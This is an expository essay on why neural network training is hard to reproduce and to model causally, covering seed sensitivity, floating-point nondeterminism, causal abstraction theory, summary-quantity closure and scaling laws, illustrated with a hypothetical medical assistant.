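Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a narrower task. It is usually more stable than training from random weights, and longer pretraining made it more stable still in image networks, but not always in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two tasks that involve judging how sentences relate, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. On one of these tasks, it was also the most accurate after fine-tuning, at 91% against 84% for the version with the least pretraining.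 Longer pretraining could also reduce stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They suggest that a model may become too closely fitted to its pretraining data, but did not test this explanation.

### Whether the growth is exponential

Kwok and colleagues also found that neither the distances nor the barriers between the copies grew exponentially over training, and that the curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost the same. A standard approximation does allow the distance to grow exponentially. With many weights, each step multiplies a small difference by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is now a matrix of curvatures. Repeating this gives an upper limit of the form d_0 · e^(λt).

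This is compatible with the exponent of 0.68 in the MNIST network. Jiménez-González and colleagues measured it at a constant, very large learning rate and found no positive exponent at small learning rates. Kwok and colleagues used a schedule that raises the rate to 0.1 and then lowers it. The time scales also differ. The exponential phase in the MNIST network lasted about 30 steps, while the ResNet-20 runs lasted thousands. A phase that short would be hard to see in measurements over a whole run.

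Such a burst could explain why the size of the perturbation made so little difference. With an exponent of 0.68, a perturbation a thousand times smaller needs only ten more steps to grow to the same size. But Kwok and colleagues did not show that such a burst happens, and they leave open what caused the growth they measured. A developer cannot use the horizon formula for an ordinary run unless the exponent is reasonably steady, even if changing one weight at the start clearly leads to a different network.

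### Rounding and parallel hardware

Training runs can differ even when the developer changes nothing. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A graphics processor splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and the order in which it combines their results may depend on the hardware and software, or vary from one run to the next.

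*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a deterministic program, which gives the same result every time on one machine, from a reproducible one, which gives the same result to the last bit on different machines. Addition order is one reason results can differ between machines, but there are others. Some processors multiply and add in a single operation and round once, while others round after each step. Some replace extremely small numbers with zero. Random-number generators on different processors can produce different sequences from the same seed, so the seed alone may not fix the initial weights.

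Differences this small can change the outcome. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a very different trained model (recounted in *Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pretraining of a language model with a billion weights from the same seed, then gave the copies the same safety training. The copies were only slightly more alike in which requests they refused than models pretrained from different seeds.

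Engineers can repeat a training run exactly if they fix the order of every operation. Donaghy and colleagues did this for OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and published the materials needed to check any training step on ordinary hardware. On the 48 processors they used, their software was about five times slower than a standard optimised version. The slowdown may be smaller for software that only has to reproduce results on one type of machine. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek made the training software for its V4 model deterministic from end to end.

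When training is exactly repeatable, hardware cannot cause differences between two runs, so any difference must come from the developer's change. The effect of that change can still grow during training, and the developer needs to know which behaviours it is likely to affect.

### Which behaviours change with the seed

The final loss of a language model varies little between training runs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a model with 300 million weights five times, varying the initial weights and the order of the data, and found a standard deviation in the loss of about 0.008, or roughly 0.2% of the loss. The loss is an average over a fixed set of about four million tokens (words or pieces of words). The predictions of runs with different weights may also lie in one low-dimensional set.

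The variation was almost the same when Kim and colleagues changed only the initial weights (0.0076) or only the data order (0.0072). If the two effects were independent and added up, changing both should have given about 0.0105, but it gave 0.0082. This fits the idea that either change alone sends training along a different path, and that making the other change as well adds little. But five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, so this is weak evidence about how the effects combine.

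Behaviour on a particular test can vary much more between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek, training one configuration three times with different seeds. The seed set the order of the data and the initial values of a small group of added weights. The test questions stayed the same, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so the variation came from training.

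| Seed | Accuracy | Answers not in the requested format | Share of reasoning in Greek | Typical length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% | 152 words |

Accuracy varied by 7.7 points across the three runs, while the length of the reasoning varied only moderately and its language did not change. The language measure was already at its maximum, so length is better evidence that some behaviours are stable. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely. The standard deviation in accuracy was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

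Part of the variation seems to come from answers close to a threshold, like the two nearly equal dose scores described earlier. One test asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. In one configuration, a new seed cut the share of true statements the model marked as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in how readily the model gives each answer in general, with no loss of reasoning ability. By contrast, fine-tuning had pushed the model so strongly towards Greek that a similar shift would make no difference.

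Training can also remove the influence of the initial weights, but it does not always do so. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer image networks whose initial weights ranged from very small to very large. With plain gradient descent on batches of 128 images and a low learning rate, the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images at every initial scale, but their average accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% to 58.6%. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread almost unchanged.

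The spread was only 4.3 points with Adam, a widely used method that adjusts the step size for each weight. It disappeared when Das and colleagues used well-tuned gradient descent with a higher learning rate, random distortions of the images, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηκ at each step, where η is the learning rate and κ sets the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of the initial weights shrinks to about e^(−κS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. When κS reaches 5, less than 1% of that contribution remains.

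This is compatible with the effect of changing one weight, because Das and colleagues compared average accuracies over ten seeds, while Kwok and colleagues compared individual networks. Two runs can end in different valleys with equal accuracy, much as two chaotic runs in the double well can be at different points while both spend a quarter of their steps above 1.

### Separating a data effect from divergence

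Suppose the company with the medical assistant removes ten forum posts about hospital parking, keeps the seed and all the other examples in place, and trains again on deterministic hardware. The new model recommends a different insulin dose in answer to one test question. Removing the posts caused the change in this run, but this does not show that posts about parking affect advice on insulin in general. Removing ten posts about hospital food, or altering one initial weight, might have changed the same answer.

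A data change is an intervention and also a perturbation. Its effect in one run combines two things: the average effect it would have over many seeds, and a remainder that depends on the path this run happened to take. Keeping the seed the same reduces the remainder only if the two runs stay similar. Let σ be the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds, and let ρ be the correlation, across seeds, between the accuracies of the changed and unchanged runs. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of

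σ · √(2(1 − ρ)).

In the earlier example, σ is one point and the true average effect is 0.3 points. If the paired runs stay close and ρ is 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.14 points, and two pairs are enough to estimate the effect with a typical error of 0.1 points. If the runs diverge until ρ is zero, reaching the same precision takes 200 pairs, as in the earlier calculation with different seeds.

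Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared data sets and training methods using single runs, but abandoned five conclusions they had already written down after an experiment with different random seeds. Results ranged over 7.7 points between seeds, more than any effect they had measured in a single run. They calculated that confirming their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. One larger finding, about a second phase of training, held up because they could compare 15 separately trained models.

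A check that takes less compute is to make a change that should have no systematic effect. The company could alter one initial weight and compare the shift in accuracy with the shift from removing the posts. If the two are similar in size, this single comparison gives no reason to attribute the second shift to removing the posts. If removing the posts has a far larger effect, the data become a more plausible explanation, although one altered weight shows only one possible size of divergence.

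Because sensitivity falls after the first steps, the company could train one model past the unstable period, save it, and start both versions from that point. The paired runs would probably stay closer together, making the effect of the data easier to measure. But the result would apply only to removing posts after the split, and it could miss any influence the posts had on the early steps that determine which network training produces.

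## Why knowing every step does not supply the right variables

Suppose the company with the medical assistant can afford enough paired runs to separate the average effect of a data change from the divergence between runs. It can then measure the effect of any change it can write into the training file. But its engineers want to know whether training on more journal articles would make the assistant more honest about what it doesn't know. The variables in the training code are weights, batches and settings such as the learning rate, and none of them represents journal articles or honesty.

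Mechanism-level knowledge means knowing the rule by which every weight changes at every step, which anyone with the code has. Variable-level knowledge means knowing how intervening on a few summary variables, such as the share of one kind of data, changes behaviour. If each change to a summary variable had one definite effect, a developer with unlimited computing power could derive all variable-level knowledge from the code. Often a change has several possible effects, and the developer then cannot compute which one the engineers meant.

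### When a summary is itself a causal model

A litre of gas contains about 10^22 particles, yet an engineer can predict how heating will change its pressure without tracking any of them. Temperature and pressure summarize the particles' motion, and they also work as causes and effects. A high-level model built from such variables is a causal abstraction of the low-level system if intervening on it gives the same results as the matching interventions on that system.

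Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave this idea a formal condition. Let τ be a function that turns a low-level state into a high-level one, such as particle speeds into a temperature. Let ω match each low-level intervention i with a high-level intervention. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed i,

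τ(low-level result of i) = high-level result of ω(i).

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2019) describes two ways to reach the same result. An engineer can intervene on the detailed system, run it and summarise the outcome, or summarise the intervention and run only the high-level model. If the system has random inputs, both methods must give the same probability distribution. In training, the first method takes a full training run, so a developer would prefer the second.

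Whether such a high-level model exists depends on the details of the system. Suppose the company takes w₁ thousand posts from one forum and w₂ thousand from another, and two test scores follow the made-up equations

z₁ = 3w₁ + w₂ and z₂ = w₁ + 3w₂.

Adding the two equations gives z₁ + z₂ = 4(w₁ + w₂), so the total number of posts fixes the total score, however the company divides the posts between the forums. If the second equation were z₂ = w₁ − w₂ instead, the total score would be 4w₁. Two data sets with the same number of posts could then have different total scores, and no equation that uses only the total number of posts could be right for both. More generally, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that in linear systems, averages of the causes and of the effects give an exact transformation if every low-level cause has the same total effect.

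Rubenstein and colleagues also prove that some processes that settle down have an exact model of their final state. If the lowest point of the earlier bowl-shaped loss is at c instead of 0, each step closes a tenth of the gap between the weight and c. After a hundred steps, the weight is very close to c wherever it started, so "final weight = c" can replace a step-by-step model of the run. The result covers interventions that hold a variable, such as c, at one value throughout the process, but not a change to c in the last ten steps, which would leave the weight partway between the old and new values. They stress that, in all their examples, allowing a larger set of interventions would make the transformations inexact.

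Beckers and Halpern argue that the condition is too permissive. Because ω is separate from τ, a modeller can choose an ω that hides real differences between the two models. A convenient probability distribution can hide others. In their stricter definitions, τ determines which interventions match. Constructive abstraction, the version they expect to be most useful, groups the low-level variables and makes one high-level variable from each group.

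One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. It works for interventions on the advertisements, but setting the third voter's vote to "yes" fixes only one of the 33 votes in a group, so it does not correspond to any particular total. Likewise, setting one training example's multiplier to 0 does not set the amount of forum data to any particular value unless the developer also fixes all the other multipliers.

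### Models that are roughly right

High-level models in science rarely meet the condition exactly. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, therefore measure how far apart the two routes end. They call the model an approximate abstraction if the largest gap, over all allowed interventions and all values of the outside inputs, is at most some number α. Their main example is El Niño, a climate pattern that researchers can recover as a summary of detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific. The summary predicts the effect of wind on temperature only approximately.

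In training, the seed is one of the outside inputs. If α is half a percentage point of accuracy, the company's model must predict accuracy to within half a point for every allowed data change and every seed. A model that ignores the seed can't do this if the highest and lowest accuracies across seeds are more than one point apart. Beckers and colleagues also define weaker standards that would suit the company better. One averages the error over the outside inputs, and another limits the probability of an error larger than a chosen size. With the second, the company could, for example, accept small errors but require that errors of two points or more occur for at most one seed in a hundred.

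### Two ways to reach the same cholesterol level

An approximate model can be useful when all the low-level ways of carrying out an intervention have similar effects. The cholesterol example shows what happens when they don't. In Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, the numbers are invented:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
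| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

An ambiguous intervention changes a summary variable that can be set in several low-level ways with different effects. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" is an example. A drug that does this through high HDL leads to a risk of 10%, and one that does it through high LDL leads to a risk of 80%.

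Observing more people does not remove the ambiguity. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. So 12% of the population have a medium total because of HDL and 32% because of LDL, and the average risk among everyone with a medium total is

(0.12 × 10% + 0.32 × 80%) / 0.44 ≈ 61%.

This figure is correct for the population as it stands, but neither drug would produce it.

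A randomised trial doesn't remove the ambiguity either. It would correctly measure the effect of whichever drug the researchers used, but Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in the trial would show that the result depended on the choice of drug. Researchers who knew only the total would do better to report the whole range, from 10% to 80%, or to say that they can't tell. They could also assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching a medium total.

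Beckers and colleagues build such probabilities into their definition. Someone could in principle bring a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A heater with a fan makes this very unlikely, so "set the room to 70°F" has a fairly definite effect in practice.

A summary variable can be suitable for predicting one outcome and unsuitable for predicting another. In one version of Spirtes and Scheines's cholesterol example, a medium total gives a 30% risk of heart disease whether it comes from high HDL and low LDL or from low HDL and high LDL. Total cholesterol therefore has a definite effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, with a risk of 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low, so setting the total to "medium" has no definite effect on that disease.

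### What "more journal articles" could mean

Suppose the company wants to raise the share of journal articles in its training data from 20% to 30%. The shares of all the sources must add up to 100%, so something else has to shrink. Assume, for simplicity, that each percentage point of journal articles adds 0.05 points to accuracy on dosing questions, each point of textbooks adds 0.08, and each point of forum posts subtracts 0.02. The extra articles then have these effects:

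- replacing textbooks: 10 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.08 = −0.3 points
- replacing forum posts: 10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.02 = +0.7 points

The same change to the share of journal articles lowers accuracy in one case and raises it in the other.

The effect can also depend on when the articles appear in training. In the bowl-shaped example, each step closes a tenth of the gap to c, so it also removes a tenth of any earlier displacement. If an article pushes the weight by a fixed amount in the last step, the whole push remains, but only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the same push remains if it comes twenty steps earlier. In a network with several valleys, an early push may matter more than a late one because it can determine which valley the run enters.

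Reviews that combine many clinical trials may also teach the assistant something different from reports on single patients. If the engineers distinguish these two kinds of article, three periods of training and two sources that the articles could replace, "more journal articles" already has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions.

The company can make the intervention definite by drawing articles at random from one archive, spreading them evenly through training, and removing forum posts at random to make room. This fixed recipe plays the same part as the heater's fan, and it has a definite average effect. The result applies only to that recipe, so the company needs new evidence if it later buys a different archive or removes textbooks instead.

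The engineers can also split the summary into more variables until the remaining differences stop mattering. If they have to keep splitting, they end up with the training file itself, which describes the intervention exactly but doesn't summarise it. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be better than an accurate but complicated one. How far the engineers must split is an empirical question, and families of related documents may be more stable units than single blocks of text.

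Honesty raises a different difficulty because its measurement depends on which test and scoring rule the company chooses. Once those are chosen, honesty is a definite outcome, with one score for each trained network. But a network that answers "unknown" more readily would score higher on a test that penalises only false statements, and lower on one that also penalises withholding known answers.

Even when a fixed test defines honesty, the effect of making an assistant more honest is ambiguous. The question "Would a more honest assistant give safer advice?" is about changing the test score, but very many settings of the weights give the same score. An assistant could reach that score by checking its answers or by refusing to discuss doses, with different consequences for patients. The score also doesn't determine how the assistant will respond to further training, since even a network with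 two weights can produce the same output from different weight settings, which training then changes differently.

### Criteria for a good variable

In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) defends several criteria for choosing variables. He takes an interventionist approach, which explains causation through what would happen under interventions. According to *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Woodward and others accept that a variable is suitable for studying an effect only if there are well-defined interventions on it with respect to that effect. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease in the first set of numbers and passes it in the second. The share of journal articles fails it for dosing accuracy until the engineers specify what the articles will replace.

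It also helps if a modeller can set each variable while holding the others fixed. Beckers and colleagues note that it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while keeping its pressure and volume constant, since the ideal gas law ties them together. The shares of three data sources have the same problem because they must add up to 100%. The company could instead use the number of documents from each source, which it can change one at a time, but doing so also changes the total amount of training.

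Interventionists also appeal to proportionality, the idea that a good explanation cites a cause no more specific and no more general than the effect requires. Suppose the assistant learned a wrong dose because many documents state it. "Posts by one particular user" is too narrow a cause if others made the same mistake, and "forum posts" is too broad if most of them never mention the drug. "Documents that state the wrong dose" fits better. To find that variable, someone has to read the documents already suspecting what to look for, because the update rule treats every document the same way.

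One objection is that these criteria depend on the purpose of the person asking. Rubenstein and colleagues admit they have no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations. The researcher also chooses the distance used in approximate abstraction. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, one researcher ignores errors about gender and another ignores errors about height, so they can disagree about whether the same model is good enough. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) notes that Woodward originally defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables, but later removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause.

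The objection is right that purpose affects which question someone asks, but purpose does not affect the answer. A cardiologist and a specialist in another disease can reasonably choose different variables, but their purposes do not affect whether two ways of reaching a medium total lead to the same risk of heart disease. Because the right variables depend on the question, the training code alone cannot determine them. Two developers with identical code can need different variables because one is asking about doses and the other about politeness.

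### A chip with nothing hidden

Even someone with a clear purpose may not find good variables by collecting more low-level data. The strongest illustration is the microprocessor study mentioned earlier, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017). Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64, that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. They recorded the simulated chip as it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and applied methods neuroscientists use on brains.

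In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and some transistors mattered for only one game. The transistors perform simple functions such as addition and have no special connection with any game, so Jonas and Kording call a finding of *Donkey Kong* transistors "grossly misleading". Each removal was a real intervention with an exact result, but the correct causal facts it produced did not add up to a description of the chip in terms of adders and registers.

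Other methods found patterns that were real but hard to interpret. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show directly helped set it. Another method infers that one part influences a second if the first part's past activity helps predict the second's. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip stores the results of arithmetic, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real high-level variables, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

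Jonas and Kording acknowledge that starting three games uses only part of what the chip can do, and they suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Newer methods might also do better. The study therefore leaves open whether good variables can be found from low-level data, but it shows that complete access and exact interventions are not enough without well-chosen experiments and some idea of what to look for. A developer who records every weight at every training step is in much the same position.

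### Testing variables that someone has proposed

Checking a proposed set of variables is easier than finding one. Méloux and colleagues compared ways of checking on ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and the 6502 chip. For each system, they made invalid versions of the explanation by altering the model, the map τ or the conditions, then tested whether each of more than thirty measures could be used to distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones.

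Some of the measures compare the two models' outputs, how strongly those outputs respond to each input, or the information inside the models. None of these reliably identified the invalid explanations. Measures based on interventions did, but only if they also disturbed the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out.

An example from their tests shows why matching outputs is not enough. The real system follows m = 2x and z = m + 3. The false explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them. But if someone sets m to 6, z is 9 in the real system and 7 under the false explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy is an established measure for neural networks that copies internal values from one run into another and checks the output. It detected only two of the six problems in this group of tests.

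In another test, the explanation left out two switches that could turn on the output when their settings differed. It looked perfect until someone changed the switches independently. A model of how the mix of training data affects accuracy could fail in the same way if it leaves out the learning rate and is tested at only one learning rate.

The measure that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error, turns the two routes into a sampling procedure. In one version, it goes as follows:

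1. Choose a high-level intervention at random.
2. Choose at random one of the low-level interventions that would carry it out.
3. Run both models and summarise the low-level result with τ.
4. Record the distance between the two results, and average it over many choices.

Some of the choices also change the variables that the explanation leaves out. Step 2 reveals ambiguous interventions. Suppose half the choices reach a medium cholesterol total through HDL and half through LDL, and the low-level risk is 10% for one half and 80% for the other. The high-level model predicts a single risk for both, so its average error is 35 percentage points for any prediction between those two values.

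The causal abstraction error detected the invalid explanations in every system. But it evaluates a supplied map, and Méloux and colleagues warn that a map can pass because it is complicated enough to hide the difficulty. Suppose a developer summarises each training file by "the accuracy that training on this file will produce". This variable predicts accuracy perfectly, but in general the developer can calculate it only by training the network. A tractable model therefore needs variables that pass the test and that a developer can measure before training.

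For most of the systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation nearly every time, although the gas needed more because its results varied more. The number needed depends mainly on how rarely the explanation fails. If it fails for one intervention in ten, 30 random interventions have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one failure. If it fails for one in a thousand, about 3,000 interventions are needed for a 95% chance of including a failure. In tests on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the number needed rose in proportion to the rarity of the error, regardless of how complex the network was internally.

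In these systems, an intervention requires running a simulator, whereas an intervention on training can require a complete training run. Thirty such runs at two months each would take five years if done one after another. Because results vary between random seeds, each intervention also needs repeated runs. If the standard deviation is one percentage point, estimating the average accuracy after an intervention to within about 0.1 points takes 100 runs, or 3,000 for all 30 interventions. The company could use much smaller networks to reduce the computation, but it would need evidence that variables that work for a small network also work for the full-sized one.

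## When a few summary quantities are enough to predict training

Testing a proposed set of summary variables can take thousands of training runs. For a few kinds of network, a proof can replace those tests, because the summary variables have their own equations, which a researcher can solve without tracking every weight.

A set of summary quantities is closed if their present values determine their next values. A planet's position and velocity together are closed, as long as the sun's gravity is the only force. Position alone is not, since two planets can pass through the same point at different speeds and be far apart a day later. For training, the question is whether any short list of numbers that includes accuracy or loss is closed.

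### A network with two weights

Closure can fail even in a tiny network, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*. Their example has two weights, a and w, and its output is their product, q = a·w. The target is 2 and the loss is ½(q − 2)². They use gradient flow, the limit in which the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the separate steps merge into continuous motion:

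da/dt = (2 − q)·w and dw/dt = (2 − q)·a.

The product rule then gives the rate at which the output changes:

dq/dt = (2 − q)(a² + w²).

The output q is not enough to predict training because it does not determine the last factor, a² + w². The weights (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) both give an output of 1, but a² + w² is 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second, so the outputs start rising at rates of 2 and 4.25. One ordinary step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes them to about 1.020 and 1.043. Someone who records only the output therefore cannot predict the effect of the next step, and "set the output to 1" is an ambiguous intervention because it does not specify the weights.

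Adding the missing factor as a second variable, K = a² + w², restores closure. Its rate of change is

dK/dt = 4q(2 − q),

which contains only q. But q and K are two numbers that replace two weights, so the description is no smaller.

The hidden difference also remains after training. The quantity K² − 4q² stays constant during gradient flow, so when both networks reach the target of 2, the first has K = 4 and the second has K ≈ 5.5. If a developer then changed the target to 3, the second network would again respond faster.

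The output q is enough to predict training if the two weights start equal and positive. They then stay equal, K is always 2q, and q follows dq/dt = 2q(2 − q), which depends only on q. Whether a summary is closed can therefore depend on the starting point.

Wang and colleagues prove that a set of summaries is exactly closed if and only if any two weight settings that give the same summary values also give the same rate of change for each summary. The coarse-grained cellular automata met a similar condition. An exact causal abstraction also meets one, with interventions in place of the passage of time.

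### From 720 weights to 15 quantities

In a larger example, closure does reduce the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues train a network with 240 hidden units that maps one number, x, to another, using three training inputs, −1, 0 and 1. Each unit has an input weight w, a bias b and an output weight a, so the network has 720 parameters. A unit computes w·x + b and applies ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies each unit's result by its a and outputs the average.

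At any moment, each unit is on for some of the three inputs and off for the others. Wang and colleagues group the units by this pattern, and in their experiment the 240 units fall into three groups. Within a group, every unit that is on applies the same kind of straight-line formula, so the group's contribution at input x is

P·x + Q,

where P adds up a·w over the group and Q adds up a·b, each divided by 240. The outputs depend on nothing else about the individual weights. The rates of change of P and Q depend on three more sums, of a² + w², a² + b² and w·b. The rates of change of those three depend only on P, Q and the current errors, so the list stops there. Five quantities for each of three groups make 15.

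Wang and colleagues solved the set of 15 equations and the set of 720 separately, using matching starting conditions, and the outputs agreed to about 13 decimal places. An approximation that fixed the network's response to errors at its initial value drifted away from these outputs as training went on.

The 15 equations also predict the effects of interventions. They hold for any target values, so a developer could change one target and compute the new course of training from 15 numbers instead of 720. This is a tractable causal model, but its range is narrow because the equations fail once any unit switches on or off at one of the three inputs. No unit did so during the short stretch of training in the experiment, but a developer could not predict from the 15 sums when one will, because that depends on the unit's own w and b.

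More training inputs would allow more patterns. If each of the 240 units had its own pattern, five quantities per pattern would total 1,200, more than the number of weights. Wang and colleagues also do not claim a general five-quantity closure for smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU, which many language models use.

The 15 quantities give the outputs at −1, 0 and 1, but need not determine the output at 0.5. Recovering the whole function takes far more quantities. The network's graph is made of straight pieces, and each unit adds one bend, with its own position and change of slope. Wang and colleagues prove that, for networks with positive input weights whose units each bend the graph at a different point, any smooth, exact summary of the function needs at least two quantities per unit, or 480 for a network with 720 weights. The summary can be up to a third smaller than the set of weights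 because doubling a unit's w and b while halving its a leaves the function unchanged.

So the large reduction came from asking about only three outputs. A company asking about dosing advice also wants to know much less than the whole function, but it would need a closed set of quantities for that question, and this proof doesn't provide one.

Wang and colleagues also varied the width from 60 to 1,920 units, with 36 seeds at each width. The typical gap between one network and the average course of training shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halved the gap. In a wide enough network of this kind, a developer can predict the outputs without knowing the seed. But the general guarantee multiplies any initial error by e^(LT), where T is the training time and L limits how fast solutions of the summary equations can separate. Over a long training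 run, this factor can make the guarantee useless, much as a positive Lyapunov exponent limits how far ahead a system can be predicted.

### The case for a theory of averages

Simon and colleagues believe that examples like these are early parts of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They expect it to describe aggregates, such as loss, curvature and the overall distribution of weights, rather than individual weights.

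Part of their case comes from networks that researchers can solve. In a linear network, which has several layers but no on–off rule, suitable data and starting weights split the task into independent components. Each component then behaves like the two-weight network with equal starting weights. If s is the component's strength in the data, its output follows

dq/dt = 2q(s − q),

and, from a small starting value q_0, it reaches half of s at time

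t = ln(s/q_0 − 1) / (2s).

With q_0 = 0.001, a component of strength 2 is half learned at time 1.9, and one of strength 1 at time 3.5. If training stops at 2.5, the network has learned 92% of the stronger component and 13% of the weaker one. A developer who changed the data to strengthen the weaker component could calculate how much sooner the network would learn it. These calculations predict what a linear network learns as well as how low its loss falls, but real networks are not linear.

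Other results describe networks in the limit of infinite width. Depending on how the network scales its output, it approaches one of two kinds of behaviour. In the "lazy" kind, each weight moves so little that the network's response to errors stays fixed, and changes in the outputs can be predicted without tracking the weights. Training then reduces to a form of linear regression. But the hidden layers hardly change, so the theory doesn't capture how real networks develop new internal representations, and it often overestimates how much data they need. In the "rich" kind, those representations do change, and theorists must follow the distribution of weights across all the units.

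A different simplification concerns the learning rate. At high rates, the weights swing back and forth across a valley instead of settling. Suppose one weight swings by δ on either side of a centre w. Averaged over the swing, its loss is about

loss(w) + ½ · H(w) · δ²,

where H is the curvature. The centre can lower this average by moving downhill or by moving to where the valley is flatter. Cohen and others reported in 2025, according to Simon and colleagues, that a smooth flow with such a penalty on curvature closely follows the whole path of training in realistic networks, for several methods that use all the data at every step. The learning rate then acts mainly by changing the penalty. This makes the effect of one setting easier to understand, but the flow still has as many variables as the network has weights. Researchers have extended the idea to random batches only in more specialised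 settings.

Some results already answer practical questions about interventions. If a developer using plain gradient descent doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and halves the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same course. Another rule, called μP, specifies how the learning rate and initial weights should change with the network's width. Under μP, the best learning rate for a narrow network is close to the best for a wide one, so a company can use small runs to choose the rate for a large network. These rules use a few summary variables to predict how well training works, but they don't predict what the network will output.

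Simon and colleagues also respond to doubts that a theory is possible. Critics point out that decades of work have not produced one. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks succeeded only recently and offer many new regularities to explain, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This makes past failure weaker evidence against a theory, though it doesn't make success likely. Critics also say that solvable networks are far too simple to explain language models. Simon and colleagues agree that such an explanation will take a long time, but note that theories of small parts, such as the rule for learning rates, are already useful. They also disagree with critics who want a theory of data instead, arguing that the field needs both.

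In reply to the idea that AI will work out the theory first, they thought it unlikely that AI working in isolation would suddenly do so. That reply now looks less convincing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post from OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes a model that resolved one open mathematical question after another, and suggests that a similar burst of progress could come in research on training as soon as 2027. But the possibility that AI will find a theory first is no reason to think that none exists.

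The hardest objection for a developer is that high-level behaviour is what matters, and a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to show it. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They place their theory farthest from psychology and say it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

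Most successful predictions from a few summary quantities concern loss, curvature or the best training settings. The clearest exception is image generators that work by removing noise step by step. A few assumptions about how these networks use local structure accurately predict some aspects of their images. Two generators with different designs can also make nearly identical images from the same noise. None of these successes lets us predict whether an AI medical assistant will say that it doesn't know a dose.

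### The range of a scaling law

Scaling laws are the most useful summary laws of training so far. A common form is

loss = E + A / C^α,

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that no amount of computation can get below, and researchers fit E, A and α to smaller runs. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the gap between the loss and the floor. The formula needs one variable that a company can set, and it takes almost no computation to use.

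A fitted law is reliable only for training runs that share what the smaller runs had in common. Simon and colleagues describe the law as holding within a family of network designs, and there is not yet a theory for reliably calculating the exponent from the design and the data. Researchers can use a fitted law to predict the effect of using ten times the computation, but not the effect of changing the training method, because a new method may change E, A and α.

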